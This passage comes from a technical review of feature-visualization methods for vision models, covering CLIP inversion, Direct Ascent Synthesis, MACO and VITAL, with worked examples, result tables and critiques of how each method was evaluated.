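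Most of their images come from a ViT-B/16, and many are easy to recognize. The caption "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" gives a picture with all of these elements, although CLIP never learned to produce images. Celebrity names give recognizable portraits. The method also exposes mistakes, such as a big kitten chasing a small dog for the caption "a big dog chasing a small kitten". This swap agrees with earlier evidence that shuffling the words of a caption hardly changes CLIP's scores.

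Training data seems to matter a great deal. ResNet-50 versions of CLIP trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs gave much poorer images than the version trained on 400 million. Kazemi and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure it.

They also used inversion to look for bias. They made 100 images for "a successful student in university" and used another CLIP model to classify each as showing a man or a woman. It classified 98 of them as men, all 100 images for a nurse as women, and 97 of 100 for a mechanic as men. When the caption specified a gender, the classification nearly always matched it.

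CLIP probably has these associations, but the percentages are a poor measure of their strength. Optimization maximizes the score, so even a slight bias toward "man" could appear in almost every image. The classifier was also a CLIP model and may share the bias, in which case it could label an ambiguous figure in a garage as a man because of the garage.

Inverting a celebrity's name can also produce sexual images. An automated checker that screens images from the generator Stable Diffusion for sexual content flagged between 60 and 94 of every 100 inversions for the names of four female celebrities, and 9 for a fifth. For four male celebrities, it flagged between 7 and 22. For most of the names, the counts were lower with a CLIP model trained on a different dataset, LAION-2B, which supports the view that training data is part of the cause.

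Harmless captions such as "a beautiful landscape" also led to flagged images. The words whose vectors were closest to this caption's were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the optimized image's were mostly insults and obscenities. Kazemi and colleagues take the flagged images as a sign of poorly filtered training data. Another possibility is that the optimizer reached a part of CLIP's space that ordinary pictures never occupy, where the nearest words mean little.

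### How optimized images outscore real ones

Real images and their captions have surprisingly low similarity in CLIP. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP to measure it for 100 pairs from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.25 for true pairs and 0.10 for mismatched ones. Images they optimized towards the same captions reached an average of 0.60 but looked nothing like the scenes the captions described.

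Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found the same in a CLIP ViT-L/14. They optimized one image for the titles of ten famous paintings at once, always raising whichever score was lowest. The resulting image is unrecognizable, but it scores 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, higher than any of the ten paintings scores with its own. The real *Mona Lisa*, for example, scores 0.32 with its title and artist.

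CLIP's training requires a caption to be closer to its own image than to the others in the batch, but it doesn't require their similarity to be near 1. Image and text vectors end up in separate regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. An optimizer can produce images, unlike any in the training data, whose vectors lie closer to the text vectors than those of ordinary images do.

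To test this explanation, Freiberger and colleagues moved the image and text vectors towards each other by a quarter of the distance between their averages. Before the shift, an image optimized for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. After the shift, the same image outscored only 3.2%, but a new image optimized against the shifted model outscored 63.2%. The gap therefore accounts for only part of the problem.

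An image can look natural even when the encoder represents it very differently from a natural image. Another version of the experiment started from a photograph and let each pixel value change by at most 15 out of 255. The result still clearly resembled a photograph, but the cosine between its vector and the original's was only 0.29.

SigLIP and BLIP, two newer models trained on images and captions, have the same weakness. Both scored altered photographs of this kind clearly higher than real images. RN50x64, a large ResNet version of CLIP, scored the two about equally. This might mean that ResNet encoders are less vulnerable, but RN50x64 was the only ResNet in the comparison.

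### Direct Ascent Synthesis

A high score is thus easy to reach without a readable picture, and readability has to come from how the optimizer searches. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) ).

Here P₁ is a single coloured pixel stretched over the whole frame, P₂ is a 2 by 2 image, and so on up to 224 by 224. The tanh keeps the pixel values within the valid range. The optimizer adjusts all the layers at once, whereas Kazemi and colleagues increase the resolution in stages.

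The sum changes which patterns grow fastest, but it doesn't rule out noise, because the finest layer alone could produce any image. Take one colour channel with 50,176 pixels, each with a gradient of size 0.001. If all the gradients have the same sign, they add up to about 50 for the single value in P₁. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.22. A pixel in the finest layer gets a gradient of size 0.001 in both cases. Fort and Whitaker use plain gradient descent, which takes steps in proportion to these gradients, so broad changes, for which many pixels' gradients have the same sign, happen much faster than grain. The weights on low frequencies in the 2017 recipe have a similar effect.

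Each run takes 100 steps. At every step the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts them by up to 56 pixels and adds noise. It averages the gradients from three ViT-B/32 CLIP models. In the published comparison, optimizing pixels directly produces an adversarial pattern. Using the altered copies and the three models adds some structure, and adding the layers produces a coherent picture. The power spectrum of an image made this way falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, as it does in natural photographs.

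The pictures are among the most natural obtained from CLIP without a learned prior, but some of their naturalness comes from additional captions. Fort and Whitaker give the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep the requested content from appearing as written words. They also reward phrases associated with polished computer graphics. Because CLIP responds so strongly to writing, an image full of letters would arguably show more faithfully what CLIP matches to the original caption.

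Averaging over three models also makes the image harder to interpret, because it shows what the models have in common and may hide what is peculiar to each. Fort and Whitaker say that one model is enough and that the other two improve quality only slightly. They also found that some CLIP models gave particularly bad results for no obvious reason. They did not report how often the method fails or have people rate the images.

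### Reconstructing an image with a diffusion prior

The target can also be the vector of a real photograph, so the result can be checked against the original. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, did this for 100 ImageNet photographs and a CLIP ViT-B/32. They searched over the input of a diffusion model until CLIP's vector for the generated picture matched the target. Structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.11 for direct optimization of pixels, 0.33 for a search using only the diffusion model's final decoder, and 0.50 for the full diffusion model.

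The diffusion model is not given the photograph a vector came from, so a close match in content has to come from CLIP. However, direct optimization was run without the random shifts or multiple resolutions that help in other work, so the comparison probably overstates the need for a learned prior.

Shirahama and colleagues guide the diffusion model while it removes noise. At each step their program estimates the finished picture, computes its CLIP vector and measures the squared distance to the target. It then uses the gradient of that distance to correct the next step. The first five steps set the layout, so the program repeats each of them 1,000 times. One image takes almost two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

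The vectors match very closely. In a repeat run on the 100 COCO photographs, the average squared distance to the target was 0.057, compared with 1.30 for the nearest other photograph in the dataset. Three graduate students recognized at least the main objects about 90% of the time, but on average rated the images only about 2.5 out of 4 for likeness and realism.

One reconstructed wolf had a badly distorted body although its vector was close to the target. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors may depend little on anatomy. The diffusion model could also have caused the distortion, and the image alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

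The same program failed when the target was a caption's vector. Caption vectors were about five times as long as image vectors, so Shirahama and colleagues shortened them to the average length of an image vector. With the shortened vectors, the objects were barely recognizable. Making an image's vector 20% longer or shorter still gave sensible pictures. They conclude that there are no real images near the caption vectors.

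*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) had already introduced a way around this. Its system, unCLIP, uses one trained model to turn a caption into a plausible image vector, then a diffusion model to turn that vector into a picture. This improves image generation, but the picture also reflects what the first model learned about which images fit a caption, so it is weaker evidence of what CLIP has learned.

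## Fixing the frequency magnitudes: the MACO method

The methods that produced readable images from CLIP either changed how the optimizer searches or added a generative model. Fel and colleagues instead restricted which images the optimizer can produce. Their method, magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), fixes the strength of each frequency, so the optimizer can change only how the frequencies line up.

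In 2023, Fel and colleagues presented MACO as the first method to make feature visualization work on large modern networks without a learned prior. This was an overstatement, since Ghiasi and colleagues had published readable images of ViT neurons the year before, also without a learned prior. MACO was still influential, and in 2025 Görgün and colleagues described it as generally considered the state of the art for both class logits and inner neurons.

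### The excess of fine detail

Fel and colleagues first used the Fourier baseline on a ViT to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took the Fourier transform of these images and of the ImageNet training photographs, then averaged the strength of each frequency within each set. The optimized images had far more energy at high frequencies than the photographs. The team did not see this excess on LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks.

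The MACO paper suggests that the baseline's extra weight on low frequencies may stop working when a network is very deep. This is plausible, since the weights slow the buildup of high-frequency noise but don't limit it. But the paper does not compare shallow and deep versions of the same architecture, and a ViT differs from VGG in much more than depth. Its use of patches or attention could also be responsible.

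Besides the excess, the baseline's images have another flaw in that they tend to repeat one motif across the frame. Correcting the spectrum need not remove this repetition. A perfectly regular tiling has an unnatural spectrum, with its energy concentrated at a few frequencies, but copies of a motif scattered at irregular positions can have a fairly natural one.

### Magnitude and phase in a row of four pixels

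A Fourier transform gives two numbers for each wave in an image. The magnitude is the wave's strength, and the phase is where in its cycle it starts.

The Fourier transform describes a row of four pixels with the values 4, 2, 0, 2 as a constant, a slow wave that completes one cycle over the row, and a fast wave that alternates from one pixel to the next. Their magnitudes are 8, 4 and 0. The transform also returns a fourth number, which mirrors the one for the slow wave. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 2, 4, 2, 0. The magnitudes stay the same, and only the phase of the slow wave changes, by 90 degrees.

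The striped row 4, 0, 4, 0 has the magnitudes 8, 0 and 8. MACO prevents this kind of grain by fixing the magnitudes. If they are fixed at 8, 4 and 0, the optimizer cannot produce these stripes, whatever phases it chooses.

Changing the phases can change a pattern's shape as well as its position. In the row 4, 0, 0, 0, all three components have a magnitude of 4. They add up at the first pixel and cancel at the others. Turning the fast wave upside down leaves the magnitudes unchanged but gives 2, 2, −2, 2, a dark pixel in a bright row. Edges in a photograph also arise where many waves line up, so an optimizer that controls only the phases can still draw objects.

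Fel and colleagues justify the choice with research on human vision, which they say shows that people recognize objects by phase, not magnitude. That claim is probably too strong, because the title of one of the five studies they cite for it calls rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process", and amplitude is another word for magnitude.

### The algorithm

Write the transform of the image as r e^{iφ}, with r holding the magnitudes and φ the phases. The program computes r once, as the average magnitude of each frequency over a large set of natural images such as ImageNet, and never changes it. It draws the starting phases at random and then solves

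maximize the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) over random alterations τ,

where F⁻¹ is again the inverse Fourier transform and the optimizer can change only φ. Each step is ordinary gradient ascent, applied to the phases instead of the pixels:

φ ← φ + η ∂f/∂φ.

The published runs use 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1. The optimizer adjusts half as many numbers as in the Fourier baseline. MACO has no penalty weight λ to tune and does not weight low frequencies.

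MACO uses two image transformations, whereas Fel and colleagues used ten for the baseline. The first adds uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the pixels. The second takes a random crop, on average 25% of the image's size, and rescales it.

The crops weaken the constraint somewhat. Fixing r sets the total energy at each frequency over the whole image, but the phases determine where that energy goes. The optimizer can therefore concentrate fine detail in one region and leave another smooth, and a crop of the detailed region won't have a natural spectrum. Small crops also favor images in which every region activates the unit, which probably explains some of the repetition in MACO's images.

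As with the Fourier baseline, the settings vary between implementations. DEEL's TensorFlow code, documented in *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, takes 32 crops per step and by default shrinks them from 50% to 5% of the image during the run. Serre Lab's *Horama*, the PyTorch version, takes six crops per step at 20 to 25% of the image and runs for 1,000 steps. Two papers that report results for MACO may therefore have tested somewhat different procedures. MACO is fast by the standards of the field, taking Görgün and colleagues 23 to 28 seconds per image.

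### Transparency masks

The program obtains the gradient for the phases from the gradient for the pixels:

∂f/∂φ = (∂f/∂x)(∂x/∂φ).

It therefore already has the pixel gradient at every step, and MACO adds up the absolute values over the run,

α = Σₙ |∂f/∂xₙ|,

where xₙ is the image at step n. A large α marks a place where small changes had a strong effect on the unit. When a viewer looks at the finished image, α controls the opacity, so that the places with little effect fade out.

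A mask is particularly useful for MACO because the magnitudes are fixed. Suppose a unit responds only to a small round object. The image must still contain the average amount of energy at every frequency, so any energy that isn't in the object has to appear elsewhere in the image. The background is then likely to contain shapes unrelated to the unit, which a viewer could easily mistake for part of the feature.

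The mask can mislead because it uses the absolute value of the gradient, which discards the sign. A high α means that the unit is sensitive to that region, but the pattern drawn there may not raise the activation. It is best to look at the image both with and without the mask.

### Three scores for class images

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on a ViT, on FlexiViT (a ViT trained to work with patches of different sizes) and on ResNetV2. For each network and method, they made 500 images, each optimized to maximize the logit of one ImageNet class, and computed three scores.

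The plausibility score is the distance between an optimized image and the nearest ImageNet photographs of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. A lower score means a more plausible image. The team computed FID using the ImageNet validation photographs and the features of Inception v3. The transferability score is the share of optimized images that another classifier assigns to the intended class, and the table below shows the average over six such classifiers.

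| Network | Method | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Average transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier baseline | 1815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1866 | 247.12 | not reported |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier baseline | 1817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1920 | 268.59 | not reported |
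| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier baseline | 1837 | 318.15 | 38% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixels | 1933 | 346.41 | not reported |

MACO had the best score in every comparison, but the margins varied widely. On the ViT, it reduced the plausibility distance by 40% but FID by only 6%. On ResNetV2, FID improved by less than 2%, although the other classifiers recognized more than twice as many of the images. On FlexiViT, plain pixel optimization had a slightly better FID than the Fourier baseline. Five hundred images is a small sample for FID, so small differences are weak evidence.

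Plausibility and FID also favour MACO by design. Both give better scores to images whose representations in a network resemble those of photographs, and MACO gives every image the average spectrum of photographs before optimization starts. Transferability is better evidence, because a natural spectrum alone doesn't make another classifier label an image as a llama. But the six classifiers were all trained on photographs and may classify images with a natural spectrum more accurately for that reason.

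None of the three scores measures faithfulness. A method that ignored the network and returned a photograph of the right class would score very well on all three. Fel and colleagues say that no single score is sufficient, and that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network.

These 2023 results were against two older methods and without the augmentations that Ghiasi and colleagues had used on ViTs. In a study by the same team, people also did better with MACO's images than with the baseline's. But in the 2025 comparison by Görgün and colleagues, MACO did much worse and often produced repetitive patterns.

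### More realism, less activation

To find out what each part of MACO contributes, the team removed the parts one after another in tests on FlexiViT. The plausibility scores in this experiment are on a different scale from those above, so they can only be compared with one another.

| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
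| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier baseline | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier baseline without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

(The published table prints the changes in FID for the crops and the noise with a minus sign, although FID goes up.)

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the logit, from about 5 to 11.7, and made the images less realistic on both measures. Removing the baseline's transformations had similar effects. Fel and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off, since an image close to natural photographs does not necessarily maximize the logit. This fits poorly with the usual description of activation maximization, because the most readable image is far from the one that activates the unit most. The table has no logits for real photographs,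 which would help show whether 5 is unusually low or 12 unusually high.

MACO beats the full baseline on every measure here. Its images are more realistic and also reach a higher logit, 5.12 against 3.22, despite the trade-off between realism and logits.

It is less clear that the fixed magnitudes caused the improvement. With all alterations removed, MACO and the baseline scored about the same. MACO was slightly better on plausibility (707.3 against 735.9) and slightly worse on FID (324.5 against 312.5). Fixing the spectrum by itself therefore did little for realism on these measures, and the large gains appeared only with the crops and noise. These may work especially well with a fixed spectrum, as the team implies by commenting that MACO benefits more from augmentation. But the baseline had different alterations, so the crops and noise might have helped it just as much.

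A fair test would give both methods the same alterations. This is now easy because the *Horama* functions for MACO and the Fourier baseline have the same default crops, noise and number of steps. The baseline's function has one additional setting, which controls how quickly the weights fall with frequency. Until someone reports such a comparison with numbers, the 2023 results support MACO as a whole more than its central idea of fixing the magnitudes.

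### Inner channels, inverted photographs and concepts

Fel and colleagues also applied MACO to channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT and to several blocks of a standard ViT. They describe the targets only as channels of a block, which could mean feed-forward neurons or coordinates of the residual stream. This ambiguity makes the results hard to compare with earlier work, where feed-forward neurons gave much better images. The three scores can't be used to evaluate these images because they require a class and so apply only to logits.

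Some of the class images for the ViT contain phantom objects. The team interprets them as a sign that the ViT ignores hue, probably because its training included random colour changes. A reader can't confirm this from the images, but it would be simple to test by changing the hue of real photographs and measuring how much the logits change.

MACO can also be used for feature inversion, which looks for an image that causes the same activations as a given photograph. If h(x) is the vector of activations in a chosen layer and x₀ the photograph, the task is to

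maximize the similarity of h(x) and h(x₀) over the phases of x.

The team did this for the layer just before the ViT's classifier. The new image is meant to show only the information from the photograph that survives to this layer.

The fixed spectrum makes an inversion harder to interpret. The photograph's magnitudes differ from the ImageNet average, so MACO can't reproduce the photograph exactly even if the layer has kept everything. If a detail is missing from the inversion, the network may have discarded it or the constraint may have ruled it out. Using the photograph's own magnitudes would remove this limit, but would also give the optimizer information that did not come from the network.

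The third use is to visualize directions in a layer instead of single neurons. Fel and colleagues found the directions with CRAFT, an earlier method of theirs that looks for patterns recurring in a network's activations. It collects the activations for many image crops in a matrix A, with one row per crop, and approximates it as

A ≈ UWᵀ,

where no entry of U or W can be negative. Each column of W is a direction, which they call a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. In the layer before the classifier of a ResNet50, a direction is a list of 2,048 numbers. MACO then searches for an image whose activations point in that direction.

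The team published the results for a ResNet50 on a website called Lens. According to Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Lens shows the ten most important concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a MACO image for each concept. Clicking an image brings up the crops in which the concept is strongest. Seeing both makes a viewer less likely to misinterpret the concept. The thesis also suggests repeating the team's human study with concept directions instead of single neurons.

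Lens covers a convolutional network, so it provides no evidence about directions in transformers. The MACO images that Thasarathan and colleagues made of SAE features are better evidence for those. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses MACO as a baseline for an SAE feature, in the newer model DINOv3. It cites Fel and colleagues but expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization". It describes a method that optimizes pixels directly, and the description doesn't mention a fixed spectrum. If the paper's code matches this description, the baseline was not MACO.

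### Which features would a fixed spectrum hide?

MACO assumes that the image a unit responds to has roughly the spectrum of an average photograph, but many real images don't. A wire fence that fills the frame has most of its energy at a few frequencies, like the striped row of four pixels, and MACO limits each of these to its average strength. MACO could therefore show the fence faintly or in a small area, but not clearly across the whole picture. It would have the same problem with a unit that responds to the dots of a printed photograph or to the grid left by image compression.

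MACO also cannot produce smooth images. A clear sky or a blurred background contains very little fine detail, but every MACO image must contain the average amount. The formula as written also fixes the image's overall brightness, because the constant term is one of the magnitudes. Units that respond to fog, darkness or lack of focus are therefore poor targets for this method.

The most important case may be a feature that a network should not have learned. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a ResNet50 trained to recognize signal lights. CRAFT showed that the most important concept for white signals was apparently a distortion along the edges of the frame, unrelated to the light. Image crops revealed this distortion, but an image with the average ImageNet spectrum might not have shown it clearly. A viewer who expected to see a lamp might also have accepted whatever else the image showed.

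If the fine grain that MACO removes raises a ViT's logit, then MACO's images give an incomplete picture of what the ViT responds to. Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViTs depend less on fine detail than ResNets do, so for ordinary photographs MACO probably leaves out little that a ViT relies on. But someone looking for weaknesses in the same ViT might be most interested in the patterns that MACO excludes.

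*Feature Accentuation* (2024) tested a version of the constraint that should have been easier to satisfy. Its method changes a real photograph to activate a unit more strongly, so the team could fix the magnitudes at the photograph's own values instead of an average. On InceptionV1, optimizing pixels directly gave adversarial noise, while both the Fourier parameterization and MACO gave meaningful changes. MACO's images were slightly noisier and had less contrast. The team judged MACO "over-constrained" in this setting and used the Fourier parameterization for the rest of its work.

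This is a visual judgement on a network where the Fourier recipe already worked well, and the team still considered MACO suitable for deeper models. But it suggests that the constraint has a drawback even when the spectrum is right for the picture. To add a striped pattern to one part of a photograph, the optimizer has to remove energy at the same frequencies from other parts.

Fel and colleagues accept the objection about spurious features. They write that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal such features, and that it could then score worse on their own measures, plausibility and FID, even though it shows a real fault in the network. They recommend using MACO together with other methods, such as the image crops from CRAFT.

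## Matching the activations of real images: the VITAL method

MACO gives an image the average spectrum of photographs but still maximizes a unit's activation. In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues instead choose real photographs that represent a class or an inner unit, record the activations these cause in several layers, and optimize an image to match the distribution of those activations. This objective penalizes an image for activating a channel too strongly.

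Matching the activations of real images discourages repetition. Suppose a channel detects dogs' eyes and we read it at six positions. A photograph of one dog might give 9 and 8 at two positions and 0 at the others, while an image tiled with eyes gives 9 everywhere. Maximizing the sum favours the tiled image, by 54 to 17. Matching the photograph's activations instead pulls four of the tiled image's six values toward zero.

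### DeepInversion and its stored statistics

The idea of matching activations is older than VITAL. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, developed DeepInversion to make substitute training images when the originals are unavailable. The statistics it matches are each channel's mean and variance, as batch normalization layers record them during training. DeepInversion starts from noise and solves

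minimize L(x, y) + R(x) + α Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ̂²ₗ‖ ),

where L is the classification error for the chosen class y, R penalizes roughness and large pixel values, and the hats mark the stored values for layer l. When Yin and colleagues made images from a ResNet-50, a separate ResNet-18 assigned 94.4% of them to the intended class. For DeepDream, which lacks the last term, the figure was 28.0%.

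The stored values describe all of ImageNet. A mixed batch of images can match them collectively, but a single picture of a tiger should not have statistics averaged over every class. This may be why batch size matters so much. In tests by Görgün and colleagues, CLIP recognized 29.9% of DeepInversion's images when they were generated 64 at a time, and 4.7% when they were generated one at a time.

A ViT has no such stored values for DeepInversion to match, but anyone with suitable photographs can compute the statistics directly. Yin and colleagues tried this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. A second network trained on the optimized images reached 83.64% accuracy with statistics from 100 real photographs and 84.44% with the stored ones. *InvCoSS* (2025) computes means and variances for the encoder blocks of ViTs trained on medical images, using one pass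 over the training data. DeepInversion's central idea therefore carries over to ViTs, but it then requires real images.

### Sort matching

Two channels can have the same mean and variance but different activations. For example, channels with the values (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, −1) both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, but the first is active at one position and the second at two. Görgün and colleagues found that real activations often don't follow a bell curve, so they match the full set of values with a method from research on artistic style transfer.

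Suppose a channel has the values z = (3, 1, 2) for the optimized image and (2, 6, 4) for a photograph. The program sorts the photograph's values into 2, 4, 6 and hands them out by rank. The largest entry of z comes first, so the first position gets 6. The smallest comes second and gets 2, and the remaining position gets 4. The target is therefore (6, 2, 4), and the loss is the mean squared error,

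((3 − 6)² + (1 − 2)² + (2 − 4)²) / 3 = 14/3.

The program holds the targets fixed while it computes the gradient, which is (−2, −2/3, −4/3). Gradient descent raises all three activations, the first one most, and backpropagation converts this into changes to the pixels. At the next step, the program ranks the new activations and reassigns the targets.

Sorting the photograph's activation values discards their positions, so the optimizer can put the dog's eyes anywhere, as long as the right number of positions respond with the right strengths. This helps because the eyes will be in different places across 50 photographs of dogs. But it also means that the loss doesn't directly control how parts fit together. The loss also sets each channel's target separately. Only the deeper layers, where a single activation depends on a large region, can constrain the arrangement. Görgün and colleagues blame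 the loss for unrealistic anatomy in their images of a Persian cat and a husky.

When there are several reference photographs, the program sorts each one's values and averages them rank by rank. The resulting target can be a pattern that none of the photographs has. For example, if a channel gives (0, 0, 8) for one photograph and (0, 0, 0) for another, the target is (0, 0, 4), with a peak half as strong as the first photograph's.

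The full loss sums the errors over channels and layers and adds small penalties for roughness and large pixel values. On ResNet50, matching only the early layers gives colours and textures, while matching deeper layers too adds shape but also high-frequency noise. For the ViTs, VITAL matches activations at five places in the network, including the projection that turns patches into tokens. The loss weights differ between models. The last block counts 100 times as much as the others on DenseNet121, but a tenth as much on ViT-L/32. VITAL therefore needs some tuning for each network, which *Plug-In Inversion* was designed to avoid.

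VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the time to run the reference photographs through the network. This is somewhat slower than MACO but faster than DeepInversion, which takes one to three minutes. Visualizing an inner unit with VITAL takes two to three minutes.

### Reference photographs and relevance scores

The reference images for a class are 50 random ImageNet training photographs with that label. For an inner unit, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into patches, enlarge them and compute the unit's average activation on each. They keep the 50 patches with the highest averages, at most one per photograph.

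Patches that activate a bird-beak unit will often show grass too, and plain matching would copy the grass into the image. The team therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the unit. They compute the weights with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a unit's activation among the activations in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then continues down through the network. The program matches

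A ⊙ R

instead of A, where A holds a layer's activations and R their relevance scores.

For example, an ear detector might receive input from an ear channel with values (6, 0, 0) and a grass channel with values (0, 5, 5). If their relevance scores are (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), the weighted values are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The loss then no longer rewards grass, but grass can still appear in the image because it would also get a relevance near zero.

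VITAL can also visualize a direction found with CRAFT by propagating relevance from that direction instead of from one unit. For the class "rabbit" on ResNet50, the five most important directions gave images of a rabbit's face, its ear, its fur, grass and a surface.

By default, VITAL generates class images without relevance scores. When Görgün and colleagues added the scores for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap and its colour remained. They describe a trade-off in which the default image is easier for people to understand but less faithful to the model's reasoning.

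### The comparison on five networks

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured the percentage of images that the visualized network assigned to the intended class, and the percentage that CLIP did. The CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, compared each image with the average vector of 80 captions per class, such as "a photo of a tiger". Each cell in the table gives the visualized network's percentage first and CLIP's second. The *Plug-In Inversion* results appear only in the appendix.

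| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet121 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.90 / 66.62 | 99.97 / 63.53 | 99.93 / 58.70 | 99.80 / 68.17 | 89.60 / 55.97 |
| MACO | 29.43 / 12.87 | 66.07 / 7.20 | 9.20 / 9.33 | 44.33 / 3.93 | 24.87 / 17.53 |
| Fourier baseline | 21.30 / 6.73 | 60.07 / 2.77 | 15.53 / 4.87 | 25.30 / 1.67 | 17.03 / 10.30 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 / 29.90 | not applicable | 100.00 / 10.00 | not applicable | not applicable |
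| *Plug-In Inversion* | 100.00 / 17.53 | 100.00 / 1.97 | 100.00 / 11.00 | 100.00 / 15.70 | 100.00 / 38.47 |
| Real photographs | CLIP only: 69.11 | CLIP only: 65.66 | CLIP only: 70.64 | CLIP only: 64.78 | CLIP only: 65.83 |

On every network, CLIP recognized VITAL's images far more often than those of the other methods. On ViT-L/16, it recognized them even more often than real photographs. They can't be more realistic than photographs, so typical colours and parts probably make an image easier for CLIP to recognize, and VITAL gets these from an average over 50 photographs.

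The networks' own percentages are harder to compare. MACO and the Fourier baseline raise the logit of one class without lowering the others. For example, one MACO image for "Maltese dog" got a probability of 0.41 for "silky terrier" and 0.20 for "coral reef". DeepInversion and *Plug-In Inversion* minimize the classification error, which also lowers the other classes, so a score of 100% is unsurprising. Such a score is also weak evidence of readability, since *Plug-In Inversion* reached 100% on ConvNeXt while CLIP recognized only 2% of the images.

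The main paper presents VITAL and DeepInversion as the only methods whose images the networks classify accurately, but in the appendix, all five networks also accurately classified images from *Plug-In Inversion*. Among the methods that use no reference photographs, it was also the best on both ViTs. CLIP recognized 38% of its ViT-L/32 images, more than twice the share for MACO.

The main paper says that its FID scores use ResNet50's features, but they match an appendix column computed with each network's own features. Scores computed with different networks' features are on different scales, which explains the enormous gap between the Fourier baseline's scores on DenseNet121 and ViT-L/32. With ResNet50's features, those two scores are 410 and 332. On this scale VITAL still did much better than MACO, scoring between 59 and 174 on the five networks while MACO scored between 281 and 419. DeepInversion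 did better than VITAL on ResNet50, scoring 36 to VITAL's 59.

### Why MACO scores worse than in its own paper

Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognized an average of 91% of MACO's images from ResNetV2 and 64% of those from a ViT. In the VITAL paper's tests, ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images made from ResNet50 itself.

The two papers used different models to classify the images. CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's labels and misclassifies about a third of real photographs, so it is a stricter test than the six classifiers. But this can't explain the low figure for ResNet50, because we would expect a network to recognize its own images at least as readily as other networks do. Either the images or the way each team presented them to the classifiers must have differed.

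One difference between the two studies is image resolution. Fel and colleagues made images of 512 by 512 pixels and kept only the central 299 by 299 to compute FID. Görgün and colleagues used 224 by 224 for the main comparison and also tried 1,024 by 1,024 on the convolutional networks. The larger images looked more readable to them but scored much worse. ResNet50's accuracy on its own images fell from 29.4% to 2.1%, and CLIP's from 12.9% to 1.6%.

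MACO's small crops may explain why, since the network rarely receives the whole picture until the test. If their average size of 25% refers to the side length, a crop from a 224-pixel image averages 56 pixels wide, and the program enlarges it fourfold. The optimizer then produces objects that look right at that magnification, so the finished picture contains many small copies. A larger image would have room for finer copies, which would be harder to recognize once the picture is shrunk to fit the classifier. Testing crops as well as whole images would show how much this matters.

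The optimizers also differed slightly (Adam in 2025, NAdam in 2023), and so did the networks. The 2025 list of settings doesn't include the number of steps for MACO. The low scores suggest that MACO is sensitive to its settings, but they don't show that the original results were wrong, because none of the 2025 runs repeats the 2023 configuration.

In the same runs, Görgün and colleagues gave the Fourier baseline MACO's crops, noise and other settings, so the main remaining difference was MACO's fixed magnitudes. The MACO paper lacked such a comparison. Across all five networks, CLIP recognized MACO's images 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as the baseline's. Fixing the magnitudes therefore seems to help, though both methods scored far below VITAL. The baseline may have been at a disadvantage, because the learning rate of 1 it took from MACO is 20 times the rate in the 2017 recipe.

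### The user study

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 volunteers to judge the images in three tasks.

In the first task, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it. In the second, they rated how well each method's image of an inner unit matched the real image patches that activate that unit most. In both tasks, the paper reports about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 for VITAL as for the other methods. In the third, participants described an image in their own words, without any hint, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion. At the 5th percentile, similarity was almost 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the others.

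The second task is the least informative because the patches it shows are of the same kind as those VITAL had to match, so a method that just copied one of them would get a top score. The third task is the most convincing evidence that VITAL's images are readable, but it tested only nine classes and no inner units.

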